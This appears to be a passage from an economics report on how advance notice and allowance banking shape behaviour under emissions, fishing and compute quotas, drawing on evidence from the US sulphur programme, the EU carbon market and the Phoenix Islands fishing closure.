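The price of sulphur dioxide allowances tripled during 2004, before the EPA had finalised the rule and six years before its first step took effect. It passed $1,200 a ton in 2005. Hurricanes and damaged rail lines made gas and low-sulphur coal scarce, which explains part of the later peak. But the 2004 rise is some of the clearest evidence that a distant cap can raise the cost of emitting now, and it happened only because firms could save allowances for the stricter years.

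Several states and power companies sued, and in July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule. It found that unlimited trading between states conflicted with each state's duty under the Clean Air Act to stop pollution that harms its neighbours. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. The court later let the rule stand until the EPA could replace it, but the replacement, finalised in 2011, set separate limits for each state and allowed little trading between them. Federal allowances no longer helped plants meet these limits, and at the EPA's 2012 auction they sold for 56 cents each.

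Saved allowances remained valid after the court rulings, in a programme that formally still existed. By 2010 emissions were down to 5.1 million tons under a cap of 8.95 million, so the number of saved allowances was still growing as they lost their value. Firms that had cut emissions early to save allowances for the stricter cap lost most of the expected return on those cuts. In the 2002 study, Ellerman and Montero had found that returns on allowances did not move with the stock market, and concluded that holders needed no extra return for risk. Their data ended in 2001, before it became clear that the main risk came from the government.

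### The EU's first trading period

Firms in the European carbon market could save allowances within the 2005 to 2007 period but could not carry them into 2008. Most governments had decided this at the outset. France and Poland had planned to allow carryover but dropped the idea during negotiations over the next period, according to *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* (Alberola and Chevallier, 2007). One reason to refuse was that governments' emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, started in 2008, so every allowance carried over would have let industry emit another tonne while those targets applied. Another was that governments had to plan the next period's caps in 2006, without knowing how many allowances would be left over.

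Traders could buy one contract for allowances delivered in December 2007 and another for December 2008, each covering a tonne of CO2 from the same installations. In April 2006 the first verified data showed that emissions were lower than expected, and within a week the 2007 contract fell from over €30 to about €15 and the 2008 contract fell to about €20. According to *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, the 2007 contract then fell from over €15 in September 2006 to zero in March 2007, while the 2008 contract stayed near €20. By spring 2007, a power company that could cut a tonne for €5 had no reason to do so until the following January.

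The two prices can also be used to estimate how likely traders thought a shortage was. For each allowance a firm was short at the end of 2007, it had to pay a €40 penalty and still deliver the missing allowance from the 2008 supply. A 2007 allowance would therefore be worth up to €40 plus the 2008 price in a shortage, and nothing in a surplus. Dividing the 2007 price by that upper value gives the implied chance of a shortage, which was about 43% when both contracts were at €30, and 25% when the 2007 contract was at €15 and the 2008 contract was at €20. Without saving or borrowing between periods, the final price had to be at one extreme or the other, since demand would almost never match supply exactly.

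Ellerman and Trotignon (2009) calculate in *Cross Border Trading and Borrowing in the EU ETS* that about 378 million allowances, 5.8% of the cap, went unused. That is more than two months of the system's emissions. They put the average price at €20.18 in the run-up to the deadline for 2005 emissions, €9.57 for 2006 and €0.14 for 2007. At the 2008 price the unused allowances would have been worth over €7 billion, though carrying them over would have lowered that price.

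The price collapse required both the ban on saving and the surplus. If allowances had been short, the price would have risen even with the ban, and if firms could have saved allowances, the surplus would only have pulled the 2007 price down towards the discounted 2008 price. Alberola and Chevallier found that prices did not follow the interest-rate rule, and that French announcements about the ban help to explain the low prices even after allowing for weather and energy costs. In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (2009), Anderson, Di Maria and Convery estimated what emissions would have been without the system and found that the surplus came from both excess allowances and real cuts in emissions.

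The EU did allow limited borrowing within the period, because each year's allowances arrived two months before firms had to account for the previous year's emissions. British installations, which were short of allowances, covered about 70% of their 2005 shortfall this way. Ellerman and Trotignon estimate that Britain was lucky to wait, spending €458 million on foreign allowances over the three years instead of at least €864 million.

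From 2008 the EU let firms save allowances from one period to the next without limit. Recession then produced another surplus, but this time the price did not fall to zero. Firms and traders exchanged 7.9 billion allowances worth €56 billion in 2012, according to the European Commission, or about €7 each. However, the surplus carried over and held the price down for years, until the EU set up a reserve to take surplus allowances off the market. The trial period's surplus had not caused this problem because firms could not save those allowances, so they expired.

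### Fish, gases and chips

Unlimited saving suits carbon dioxide because the harm depends mostly on the total emitted over decades. It does not suit fish, because a catch limit protects a stock from being fished too hard in any one year, and a fleet that saved ten years of unused catch and took it all at once could destroy the stock. Uncaught fish also breed, but some die. A fleet may also have missed its limit because there were fewer fish than scientists thought, in which case saving would add to next year's catch just when managers ought to lower it. Fisheries that allow carry-over therefore usually restrict it to a small amount. EU rules, for example, let a country carry up to 10% of its yearly share of many stocks into the next year.

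For other quotas, one has to ask whether holders can save the allowance and also whether they can store the thing it covers.

| Quota on | Saving the allowance | Storing the thing itself |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions in the EU since 2008 | Yes, without limit | No |
| Fish catches | Often a small part, sometimes none | Only by leaving fish in the sea |
| Refrigerant gases in the US | No | Yes, in cylinders |
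| Purchases of AI chips | Depends on the rules | Yes, but chips age |
| Chip-hours | Depends on the rules | No |

The United States is phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, by limiting how much firms may produce or import. The allowances expire at the end of each year, but companies can still save by importing their full amount while the quota is loose and storing the gas for the strict years. Similarly, if a government capped chip purchases and left some headroom, companies could buy more chips than they need now and run them after the quota binds. Storing chips costs more than storing gas, because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity, but a quota on purchases still encourages stockpiling before the limit starts.

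Nobody can store a chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. If the quota covers chip-hours and allowances expire each year, companies lose any they have not used, as they did in the EU in 2007. A government could still let companies save the legal right to unused hours, but they would need spare chips to use those hours later, so the number of chips in existence would limit how quickly they could do so.

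Saving creates a further problem for quotas on AI training operations that it doesn't create for carbon quotas. If a company may use 10^26 operations a year and saves three years' worth, it can put 4 × 10^26 into a single training run in the fourth year, and the result may be a much more capable model than any it could have trained within the yearly limit. Better algorithms add to the gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central but very uncertain estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an operation saved for one year achieves what six would have achieved a year earlier, a return far above any interest rate. A company would have to weigh this against the revenue and market position it loses by waiting. Saving unused allowances from the early years could therefore undermine a quota meant to slow the most capable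 models.

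## Checking whether firms invest for the future limit

A later limit can affect what firms do today through saved allowances and through the long life of the plants they build. A cement kiln or power station that opens this year may run for 30 years, so if a cap starts to bind in ten years, the plant would spend two-thirds of its life under it. Changing a plant's emissions is expensive once it is running, so its owner has good reason to consider the later limit before building.

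Suppose a company can choose a cleaner plant design that emits one tonne less in each of 30 years. Firms can't save allowances for later use, so allowances cost nothing for the first ten years, while the cap is slack, and €50 each for the next twenty. At 5% interest, the future savings are worth about €380 today, so the company should be willing to pay up to that much more for the cleaner plant. If allowances cost €50 from the first day, the figure would be about €770. The distant cap therefore gives about half the incentive of an immediate one.

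Few companies are that patient. Martin, Muûls and Wagner (2011), in *Climate Change, Investment and Carbon Markets and Prices*, interviewed managers at almost 800 manufacturing firms in six European countries. On average, the firms wanted energy-saving investments to pay for themselves within four years. For equipment that lasts 15 years, that means a return of 24% a year. At that rate, the company in the example would pay only €24 more for the cleaner plant. A manager who applied the four-year rule literally would pay nothing extra, because the savings start in year eleven. Firms may be more patient about a new plant than about better boilers, but even a fully credible quota can have little effect if it binds only many years later.

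### Reading credibility from a price

Since doubts about a cap lower the price of a saved allowance, one can work backwards from the price to the doubts. Let q be the probability that traders give the cap of surviving. With interest rate r over T years, the price rule for saved allowances becomes

price today = q × (future price if the cap holds) / (1 + r)^T

If analysts expect a price of €120 in ten years under the cap, and the interest rate is 5%, a guaranteed €120 in ten years would be worth about €74 today. If allowances now sell for €44, q is 44/74, or about 0.6.

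The formula assumes that somebody holds saved allowances for the whole ten years, that traders look that far ahead, and that holders want no extra return for political risk. It also assumes that allowances become worthless if the cap fails, but governments more often loosen a cap than abolish it, and a loosened cap can still support a price. Small changes to these assumptions change the result a lot.

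| Change to the example | Implied q |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Interest rate of 3% | 0.49 |
| Interest rate of 8% | 0.79 |
| Future price of €90 if the cap holds | 0.80 |
| Future price of €150 if the cap holds | 0.48 |
| Allowances still worth €40 in ten years if the cap fails | 0.40 |

The formula is more useful for interpreting sudden price changes than price levels. When a US court struck down the stricter sulphur rule in 2008, allowances lost almost two-thirds of their value in a day. The cost of cutting sulphur cannot have changed much overnight, so nearly all of the fall must have come from lower expectations that the rule would take effect. Slower price changes are harder to interpret because costs may have changed too.

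The EU's allowance price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80, while the market still held a large surplus. In *EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors*, Sitarz, Pahle and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this with a model of the European power sector that includes a simpler representation of industry. They ran it once with firms that plan all the way to 2070 and once with firms that plan ten years ahead and revise their plans every five. Before 2018, actual prices were closer to the modelled prices for short-sighted firms. From 2019 they matched those for far-sighted firms, which were €20 to €30 under the rules of that time and €70 to €90 under the stricter cap that the EU proposed in 2021. Tightening the cap could not produce the rise if firms stayed short-sighted. Purchases by outside investors could not produce it either, because at a realistic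 5% of auctioned allowances they raised the modelled 2025 price by less than €10.

Sitarz and colleagues conclude that the reforms made the cap more credible and that firms therefore began to look further ahead. Their model includes a measure of how far ahead firms plan but none of credibility, so the link between the two is a hypothesis. Anything else that raised the expected cost of cutting emissions could also have raised prices. Pahle warns in a statement by PIK, the Potsdam research institute where the team works, that falling prices are just as ambiguous.

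The team also simulated a loss of credibility in 2025. The allowance price fell below €30, and over the next ten years firms built onshore wind about a third as fast as they would under the cheapest plan for meeting the cap. Coal plants ran for longer as a result. If firms behave like those in the model, a government that lets people doubt its distant cap will see the harm within a few years.

### Firms that expected a stricter cap

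Martin and colleagues interviewed factory managers by telephone between August and October 2009, when the EU's cap was slack for many firms but due to tighten in 2013. Almost 40% of regulated firms said they could carry on as usual under their current allowances, and fewer than 10% expected to be able to after 2012. Interviewers asked open questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5 without the managers knowing about the scoring. The interviewers were not told how well each firm was performing.

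Being in the EU system was a poor predictor of whether a firm did low-carbon research. But firms that expected a stricter cap did more research on products that help customers cut emissions, such as fuel-saving tyres. The strictness of the current cap made no difference to this research. Research on cleaner production methods followed a less clear pattern and was linked more to the current cap than to the expected one.

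This correlation could arise because a firm without cheap ways to cut emissions will consider the cap strict and may also do more research, whatever it expects from the government. Martin and colleagues therefore used a rule that the European Commission had proposed for the years after 2012. Sectors would keep getting free allowances if their trade exposure or their carbon costs exceeded 30%, or if trade exposure exceeded 10% and carbon costs exceeded 5%. Firms on both sides of this line faced the same allowance price in 2009, so they differed mainly in what they could expect later. Firms just inside the exemption scored about one point lower on product research than firms just outside it, a large gap on a five-point scale.

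Of the European evidence, this study most cleanly separates the effect of expected prices from that of current prices, but the result is odd. In theory, free allowances should not weaken the incentive to cut emissions, because a firm that uses an allowance gives up the money it could have sold it for. Firms' forecasts of the allowance price should matter a great deal, but they did not significantly predict research. The team suggests that having to buy allowances brings emissions to the attention of senior managers. If that is right, the firms were preparing to pay for allowances, and a future cap would affect research less if the government promised to hand them out free.

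Many managers also could not say what future price they expected, so it is hard to assume that firms plan around one. Even in the glass industry, where managers were most likely to have a view, only 55% could say what they expected a tonne of carbon dioxide to cost. Their answers for 2020 ranged from zero to €500, with a median of €30.

### French factories before and after 2005

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) measures what French manufacturers did, rather than what managers say in interviews, using government data on fuel use, tax returns and investment from 1996 to 2012. It compares 149 regulated firms with unregulated firms in the same sector that had similar emissions, size, capital and energy mix in 2000. Similar firms can be regulated differently because the EU rules apply to each installation separately. A firm with a 25-megawatt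 boiler at one site and a 5-megawatt boiler at another is regulated because one of them exceeds 20 megawatts, while a firm with a 15-megawatt boiler at each site is not.

The EU published its first proposal for the system in 2000, passed the law in 2003 and began trading in 2005. If firms invest in advance, the regulated ones should have started to differ from their pairs between 2001 and 2004, but the estimated difference was 1.4% for both emissions and capital, well within the margin of error. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an early cut in emissions of more than about 4% and an early rise in capital of more than about 6%.

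This is the most direct European test of the claim that a quota changes investment before it starts, and it did not support the claim. However, the conditions were poor because governments had not yet settled how strict the caps would be, and a firm that cut emissions in 2003 earned no allowances for doing so. The firm might even have received fewer allowances later if its government based free allocations on recent emissions.

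After trading began, the regulated firms emitted 14% less than the firms they were paired with in 2005 to 2007 and 16% less in 2008 to 2012. Their output and employment did not measurably fall. Their capital stock was 8 to 10% larger, though this result is statistically weaker, and they spent more on lower-emission production equipment. Colmer and colleagues estimate that the system cut emissions by an average of 5.4 million tonnes a year over the whole period, between 28% and 47% of the total fall in French industrial emissions.

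The emissions gap between the paired firms was widest around 2007 and 2008. During 2007 an allowance for that year was almost worthless, so the regulated firms were limiting their emissions when emitting cost them almost nothing. They may have been preparing for 2008, when allowances would be valuable again. But a firm that installed an efficient boiler in 2005, when allowances were expensive, would have kept using it in 2007 whatever it expected. The French figures after 2005 therefore combine the effects of the expected limit and earlier allowance prices.

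### Emissions cuts at a low price

Allowances were cheap for most of the following decade, at around €5 for much of the period after 2013. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, estimated what emissions in 25 EU countries would have been without the system. They projected a path for the covered sectors from the sectors outside the system, economic output, and hidden trends that their statistical model extracted from the data. Counting from 2008, emissions in the covered sectors averaged 11.5% below that path (95% confidence interval 5.4% to 16.9%). The saving from 2008 to 2016 was 1.2 billion tonnes, about 7.5% of the emissions covered by the system and 3.8% of all EU emissions.

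Bayer and Aklin argue that firms cut emissions while emitting was cheap because they believed it would become expensive. That would be encouraging for anticipatory quotas, but the study measures emissions, not beliefs. Some firms also had a reason to cut anyway, since even the low price made emitting cost something.

Banking also casts doubt on the argument. From 2008, firms that expected allowances to become expensive could buy cheap ones and keep them, and if many had done so, the price would have risen. A price that stays at €5 for years suggests that traders either expected little scarcity or did not believe in the cap. Bayer and Aklin point out that successful cuts also lower the price, by reducing demand for allowances. But that keeps the price low only if people expect further cuts to stay cheap, in which case firms have no high future costs to prepare for.

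The emissions estimates and the finding by Sitarz and colleagues that prices before 2018 looked short-sighted could both be true if the firms that cut emissions were not the ones that set the price. In the 2009 interviews, about 30% of regulated firms treated the system purely as something to comply with, and most did not trade at all. Such a manufacturer might choose a cleaner kiln because it expects a stricter cap in 2025, without buying allowances on that expectation. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

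### Patents and research spending

Research ought to respond most to expected limits, since its benefits come only years later. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used the same installation-level rules to compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. It found that the EU system raised low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patents. Because these firms hold only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, the European total rose by less than 1%. The study found no sign of an effect on companies outside the system.

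Those outside companies include many of the firms that make low-carbon equipment. Climate Policy Initiative's *Relative Importance of different Climate Policy Elements for Corporate Climate Innovation Activities* (2011) reports a survey in which technology suppliers rated long-term climate targets as significantly more important than the EU system, both for their own research and for demand for their products. A distant target may therefore influence suppliers in a way that patent comparisons between regulated and unregulated firms can't detect. However, the surveyed companies generally ranked fuel and electricity prices, and specific rules such as guaranteed prices for renewable power, above every kind of climate policy in the survey.

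British firms behaved as one would expect if they were preparing for a later limit. Calel reports in *Adopt or Innovate* that regulated firms took out more low-carbon patents and spent more on research, without clearly lowering their emissions per unit of output in the short term. Earlier trading programmes had mostly led firms to install equipment that already existed. But Rogge (2016), reviewing the wider literature, finds a very limited effect on technological innovation and a clearer one on how companies organise themselves. Hopes for innovation were high at first but largely faded once the cap proved loose and the price collapsed.

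Neither patent study separates the effect of the expected price from that of the current price, so the 10% is an estimate of the whole system's effect.

### Waiting for the judges

A limit that might disappear gives firms a reason to postpone investing. Suppose a power company can buy a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from exhaust gas, for $100 million. The scrubber saves $150 million if a new rule survives in court and nothing if it doesn't, and the rule has an 80% chance of surviving. Building now has an expected gain of $20 million (80% of 150, minus 100). Waiting for the judgment and building only if the rule survives has an expected gain of $40 million (80% of 50). The company should wait unless the delay costs it more than $20 million. If the odds were the same but no judgment were coming, it should build at once. A pending lawsuit can therefore delay investment more than equal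 uncertainty that no ruling will resolve.

Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, studied the lawsuits against the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which set a stricter sulphur limit due to start in 2010. Most of the lawsuits threatened the whole rule, but Florida, Minnesota and Texas also argued that they in particular should not be covered. Coal plants in these three states were therefore less likely than others to face the new limit. In the meantime, they needed the same federal allowances at the same price as plants elsewhere, so comparing the two groups separates the effect of the expected limit from that of the current price better than any of the European emissions studies do.

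Plants in Florida, Texas and Minnesota installed fewer scrubbers and cut their emission rates less than plants in other states under the rule. They relied more on options they could reverse, such as buying allowances or low-sulphur coal. In December 2008 the court kept Florida and Texas in the rule and released Minnesota. Plants in Florida and Texas then became relatively more likely to install scrubbers. The April 2017 draft of the study estimates that the uncertainty raised compliance costs by $252 million because it delayed worthwhile investments.

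A selection effect seems unlikely because plants in the three states had not responded differently to earlier sulphur rules, and the result holds among companies that owned plants both inside and outside those states. The study can't separate the effect of the advantage of waiting for a ruling from the effect of the lower chance of regulation, since both predict fewer scrubbers before the judgment and more after it.

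Despite the lawsuits, plants in the rule's sulphur programme more than halved their emissions between 2005 and 2010. They had a strong reason to act early, because allowances issued before 2010 would keep their full value under the new rule, while later ones would cover only half a ton each. The recession and fuel prices contributed too, so not all of the fall can count as preparation.

Renewable energy shows a similar pattern. Dorsey cites a 2012 study by Fabrizio, who found that state requirements to use renewable power raised investment on average, but significantly less in states that had reversed energy regulation before. Wang, Wurgler and Zhang (2023), in *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, used the weather to isolate the effect of uncertain subsidies in China. Weather changes air pollution, and pollution affects how much subsidy a city receives. Where this made subsidies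 less predictable, firms did less green research, applied for fewer patents and employed fewer research staff. *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023) finds that companies short of money invest less in cutting pollution than other companies do, and that the gap widens when future rules are more uncertain, for example around close elections for state governor.

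Brooke Wang finds that firms respond to uncertainty about climate policy by adopting technology that cuts pollution, the opposite of what the scrubber example predicts. In periods of high uncertainty, polluting firms also faced more penalties and enforcement from the federal regulator, and institutional investors sold more of these firms' shares.

This may depend on what the uncertainty is about. When politicians start to discuss a limit where none exists, uncertainty rises because the chance of a limit is no longer close to zero, and firms have more reason to prepare. Uncertainty also rises when opponents sue to remove an existing limit, because the limit is now less likely to survive. An index that counts newspaper articles about uncertain climate policy will go up in both cases. An anticipatory quota that has become law belongs to the second case, so the evidence from the sulphur rule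 is more relevant.

The largest recent study, *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole economy. It builds an index of uncertainty from newspaper coverage and uses a statistical technique to isolate changes that economic conditions did not cause. When uncertainty rose, output fell and prices rose. Investment and research spending fell more sharply in firms more exposed to climate change. Emissions also fell, whereas uncertainty in the sulphur case had left them higher. Both results are possible because an economy that produces less will also emit less, even if its plants are no cleaner. A fall in total emissions after a government announces a distant cap could therefore come from uncertainty about the cap as well as from confidence in it.

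### Recession, fuel prices and subsidies

The European estimates cover a period that included the 2008 financial crisis, large changes in fuel prices and heavy subsidies for renewable power, any of which could have cut emissions even without the cap.

The recession can't explain the French result for 2005 to 2007, which came before it. For 2008 to 2012, Colmer and colleagues controlled for the rise in unemployment in each firm's region and industry, and the estimated cut shrank only from 16.3% to 14.5%.

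Bayer and Aklin have more difficulty separating the policy's effect from the recession's, because their estimated effect appears around 2008, when the recession began. They control for each country's economic output and for shocks that hit countries differently. But recessions hurt steel and cement more than transport or heating, and national output does not fully capture that difference. They also tried other starting dates up to five years before or after 2008 and found no similar drop. This makes it less likely that a climate policy from another year caused the drop, but it does not rule out a recession that began in 2008.

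Fuel prices matter most for power stations, which can switch between coal and gas. Most activities outside the EU system cannot switch, so they are a poor guide to what power stations would have done without it. The French study avoids this problem by leaving out power stations and comparing firms within one industry. It also found that regulated firms did not switch towards gas or buy more of their energy as electricity, which suggests they used more efficient equipment. Some doubt remains because the firms were imperfectly matched. In 2000 the regulated firms emitted about two and a half times as much as the firms they were paired with, so a rise in energy prices would have given them a stronger reason to save fuel.

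Subsidies seem to matter little for the French factories, since guaranteed prices for renewable electricity did not affect the two groups differently. They could matter more in the EU-wide estimate, because subsidised wind and solar power displaces coal and gas plants that the cap covers. Bayer and Aklin got similar results when they accounted for renewable electricity production and carbon taxes.

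The cut by French manufacturers is probably real, but its size is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Colmer and colleagues calculate that the result would remain statistically convincing if other shocks explained up to 46% of the cut, which would leave a cut of about 8%. When they kept only closely balanced pairs, they lost almost half the sample and no estimate was statistically significant, although the 2005 to 2007 cut stayed similar in size. Studies they cite from other countries found cuts in Norway but none in Germany or Lithuania. For the covered sectors as a whole, 7.5% is a reasonable central figure for the saving, but the true figure may be lower if the recession hit heavy industry harder than modelled.

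These figures include the effect of the price firms were already paying, so they are upper limits on the effect of the expected tightening. The estimated effect of expectation alone ranges from almost nothing, in French factories before 2005, to roughly half of the cuts American power plants made in the first five years of the sulphur programme. Congress had already written the American plants' cap for the following decade into law, and the plants could save an allowance for every ton they cut early. A French factory that cut a tonne in 2003 received no credit for it when trading began.

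## Choosing how much notice to give

A government that gives years of notice makes its quota cheaper to meet, but it also gives people time to get round it.

Notice saves money mainly because it lets owners replace equipment as it wears out. Suppose a government will require cleaner boilers, a boiler lasts 15 years, and factories own equal numbers of every age. Without notice, owners scrap boilers that have, on average, half their life left. With five years' notice, owners replace the oldest third with cleaner ones as they wear out, and the average loss across all boilers falls to 22% of a boiler's life. Ten years' notice lowers it to 6%. The first five years of notice save more than the next five.

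Sarkis (2026), in *Climate Policy and the Energy Transition*, uses a model of a whole economy to estimate the value of a gradual start. In the model, fossil fuel use can fall overnight, but renewable power and pollution controls take years to build. Phasing in an emissions cap instead of imposing it at once improved welfare by 2.26 percentage points when the cap covered firms and households, and by 5.06 points when it covered only firms. Subsidies for renewables and a tax on fossil energy reduced the harm from a sudden cap, but it still left welfare much lower than a gradual cap did. The comparison does not show how many years are enough.

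Giving notice risks an early rush. Before the limit starts, people may use more of the technology, stock up on it, or build a record of high use to claim a larger share of the quota.

### Using more now

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn (2008) argued in *Public policies against global warming* that climate policy could speed up global warming by alarming the owners of fossil fuels. He called this the green paradox.

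The argument starts with the owner of an oil field, who faces the same choice as the holder of a saved allowance: sell now and invest the profit, or wait for a higher price. If i is the interest rate, P the price and g the cost of extraction, the two choices pay equally when

i = (yearly rise in P) / (P − g)

If a government announces a limit on oil use that starts in ten years, owners of oil reserves expect to earn less from sales after that date, so they pump more now. The extra supply lowers today's price and buyers burn more, so emissions rise before the limit starts.

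A small example shows what the argument depends on. Owners have 100 units of oil to sell over two periods. The interest rate is zero, and the price in each period is 100 minus the quantity sold. Without a cap, they sell 50 units in each period at a price of 50. The government then announces a policy that caps second-period sales at 30 units.

| | Use in period 1 | Use in period 2 | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
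| No cap | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Cap of 30 in period 2, oil costs nothing to extract | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Cap of 30 in period 2, 20 of the units cost 40 each to extract | 60 | 30 | 90 |

If extraction is free, then before the cap binds, owners sell everything they couldn't sell afterward, so the cap only shifts use earlier. If some oil is expensive to extract, its owners stop selling when the price falls to 40, and ten units stay in the ground. The cap still shifts some use earlier, but it also reduces total use.

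Sinn thought the second row of the table was closer to the truth. Producing a barrel of crude oil cost only about 15% of its price in 2006, and Sinn doubted that any substitute would become cheap enough to leave large stocks unsold. The third row fits coal better. Known coal reserves would last more than a century at current rates of use, and mining gets more expensive as companies move to more difficult seams.

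In *The Green Paradox*, Sinn (2015) gives a rule for when owners extract sooner. It depends on the "price wedge", the amount by which a policy would lower the price producers receive if they kept to their old plans. Owners bring extraction forward if the wedge, discounted to today at the interest rate, grows over time, and postpone it if the discounted wedge shrinks. At 5% interest, a constant wedge of $20 a barrel starting today has a present value of $20 for a barrel sold now but only about $12 for one sold in ten years, so owners have a reason to wait. If the same wedge starts in ten years, its present value is zero until then and about $12 when it arrives, so owners extract sooner. An anticipatory quota creates no wedge until people expect it to bind, so under Sinn's assumptions it always brings some extraction forward.

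Sinn believes the paradox explains why oil in 2015 cost about the same, after inflation, as just before the price jump of 1979. Many other things affected the oil price over those 36 years, including owners' fear of losing their fields to political upheaval, which Sinn also mentions. The tests below cover much shorter periods.

### Coal before the American sulphur cap

President George H. W. Bush proposed the Acid Rain Program in the summer of 1989 and signed it into law in November 1990. Its cap took effect in 1995, so mines had at least four years to sell coal that would soon be harder to sell. In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) looked for three signs of a rush to sell: cheaper coal, more coal burned, and a switch to coal with more sulphur.

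Spot prices, which plants pay for coal delivered immediately, were about 9% lower in 1990 to 1992 than in the previous three years, after adjusting for transport costs, coal quality and gas prices. The extra discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%, which fits the theory, since that coal stood to lose the most value.

The estimated price drop comes from a before-and-after comparison, with no control group of mines unaffected by the law. Prices also recovered in 1993 and 1994, when owners should have been most eager to sell. Di Maria and colleagues suggest that a seven-month miners' strike caused the recovery.

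The evidence on coal use is better because it compares two groups of power plants in the same states. Plants covered by the cap from 1995 had faced no federal sulphur limits, so they were free to burn more coal, while the others already had to meet federal standards. The plants due to come under the cap did not increase their coal use relative to the others, except for those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market, which raised their purchases by roughly 15% relative to the rest of the group. The plants due to come under the cap also did not switch to dirtier coal, and by 1991 they were buying cleaner coal on the spot market, apparently to prepare for the cap.

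Di Maria and colleagues list several reasons why the rush stayed small. Most plants bought coal under contracts that lasted about ten years. Many already ran close to full capacity, and four years of cheap coal wouldn't justify enlarging an old power station. Some state regulators also required plants to submit their compliance plans in advance, and those plants cut their sulphur earliest. An industry with spare capacity and no long contracts could respond much more strongly to the same fall in prices.

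### A climate bill that failed

In June 2009, the US House of Representatives passed a climate bill, known as Waxman-Markey, that would have capped emissions from 2013. The Senate spent the next year on a similar bill, but the effort collapsed in April 2010 when Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew just before the planned unveiling.

Lemoine (2013), in *Green Expectations*, used the bill's collapse to test whether the prospect of a cap had been lowering the price of coal. If it had, the price should have risen when that prospect faded, and it rose by $1.30 a short ton. Lemoine calculates that the threat of the bill had worked like a subsidy of at least $0.60 for each ton of carbon dioxide from coal. The published version, Lemoine (2017), attributes the price response to increased storage of coal and estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by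 April 2010, which is less than one day of US emissions.

Lemoine infers from movements in natural gas prices that the bill, had it passed, would probably have raised emissions before 2013 but lowered them in total. Because it failed, nothing offset the extra emissions. A proposal that people partly expect to become law can therefore raise emissions if it fails.

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding in the Gulf of Mexico that week. It is also unclear when traders learned of Graham's decision. In a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass, the odds fell five points on Saturday and five more on Sunday, then rose almost five on Monday.

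Their own test uses data from every day of that market over a year and a half. When the odds of the bill rose, prices fell for oil futures, which are contracts to deliver oil later at a fixed price. Prices fell more for contracts with more distant delivery, as expected if traders were revising the whole future path of prices. Oil in storage also fell, whereas a temporary price drop usually leads people to store more.

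The correlation does not seem to arise because low oil prices made the bill easier to pass. The effect was larger on days when the odds moved sharply, usually because of committee meetings scheduled weeks before, and oil prices did not respond to the next day's change in the odds. Oil prices also fell after two court decisions, one Dutch and one American, that made limits on fossil fuels more likely.

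Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil use by 2% in the short run, a large effect for one country's law. This is an extrapolation, since the bill never passed. The debate itself added about 8 million tonnes of oil use, roughly a day of world consumption. Both studies of the bill infer the extra fuel use from prices. The sulphur study measured fuel use and found that most plants did not respond to lower prices, so the studies of the bill may overstate the increase.

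### Investors who cancel power stations

A future limit also discourages people from building things that burn fuel. According to the Green Fiscal Policy Network, Nico Bauer and colleagues (2018) analysed this effect together with the green paradox, using two models of the energy system and the economy. They found that, on balance, emissions fall before the policy starts. In UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal*, Bauer explains that investors begin to leave coal power ten years before a carbon price arrives, because they realise that new plants will have fewer years to make money. This cuts emissions by 5 to 20%, depending on how strict the policy is.

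According to IISD, a think tank that follows environmental negotiations, the result assumes that governments can commit to a strong policy several years ahead, that carbon has the same price everywhere, and that investors believe the promise and adapt shrewdly. The team's own institute, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, also says in *Coal phase-out* that the announcement has to be credible. Real investors may well respond less. French manufacturers showed no measurable response in the four years before the EU's carbon market opened, when nobody knew how strict it would be.

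The studies mostly disagree about which decisions people can still change. Over a few years, the number of power stations is almost fixed, so owners mainly decide how much to run them, and cheaper fuel can only increase that. Over ten years or more, investors can cancel stations that would have run for decades. A long notice period is therefore less dangerous where use depends on expensive, long-lived equipment that nobody has built yet than where people can start using idle equipment at once, as in fishing.

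### Fishing in the Phoenix Islands

Kiribati, a Pacific island state, closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is roughly the size of California, to commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. The closure, a quota of zero for one place, was publicly announced long in advance. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) measured what boats did before it took effect.

They used satellite tracking of fishing vessels from 2012 to 2016, with software that estimates from a boat's movements whether it is fishing. Their comparison area was the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, the Line and Gilbert Islands, which are 500 to 1,000 km away. These waters are under the same government, and boats there catch the same kinds of tuna. They dated the start of the notice to 1 September 2013, when a possible full closure first appeared in Google searches.

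Until August 2013, fishing hours per square kilometre followed nearly identical trends in the Phoenix Islands and the comparison area. Then they rose in the Phoenix Islands but stayed level in the other area. McDermott and colleagues estimate that anticipation of the closure increased fishing by 130%. Fishing in the Phoenix Islands dropped almost to zero after the closure, but the ban took about a year and a half to offset the extra fishing.

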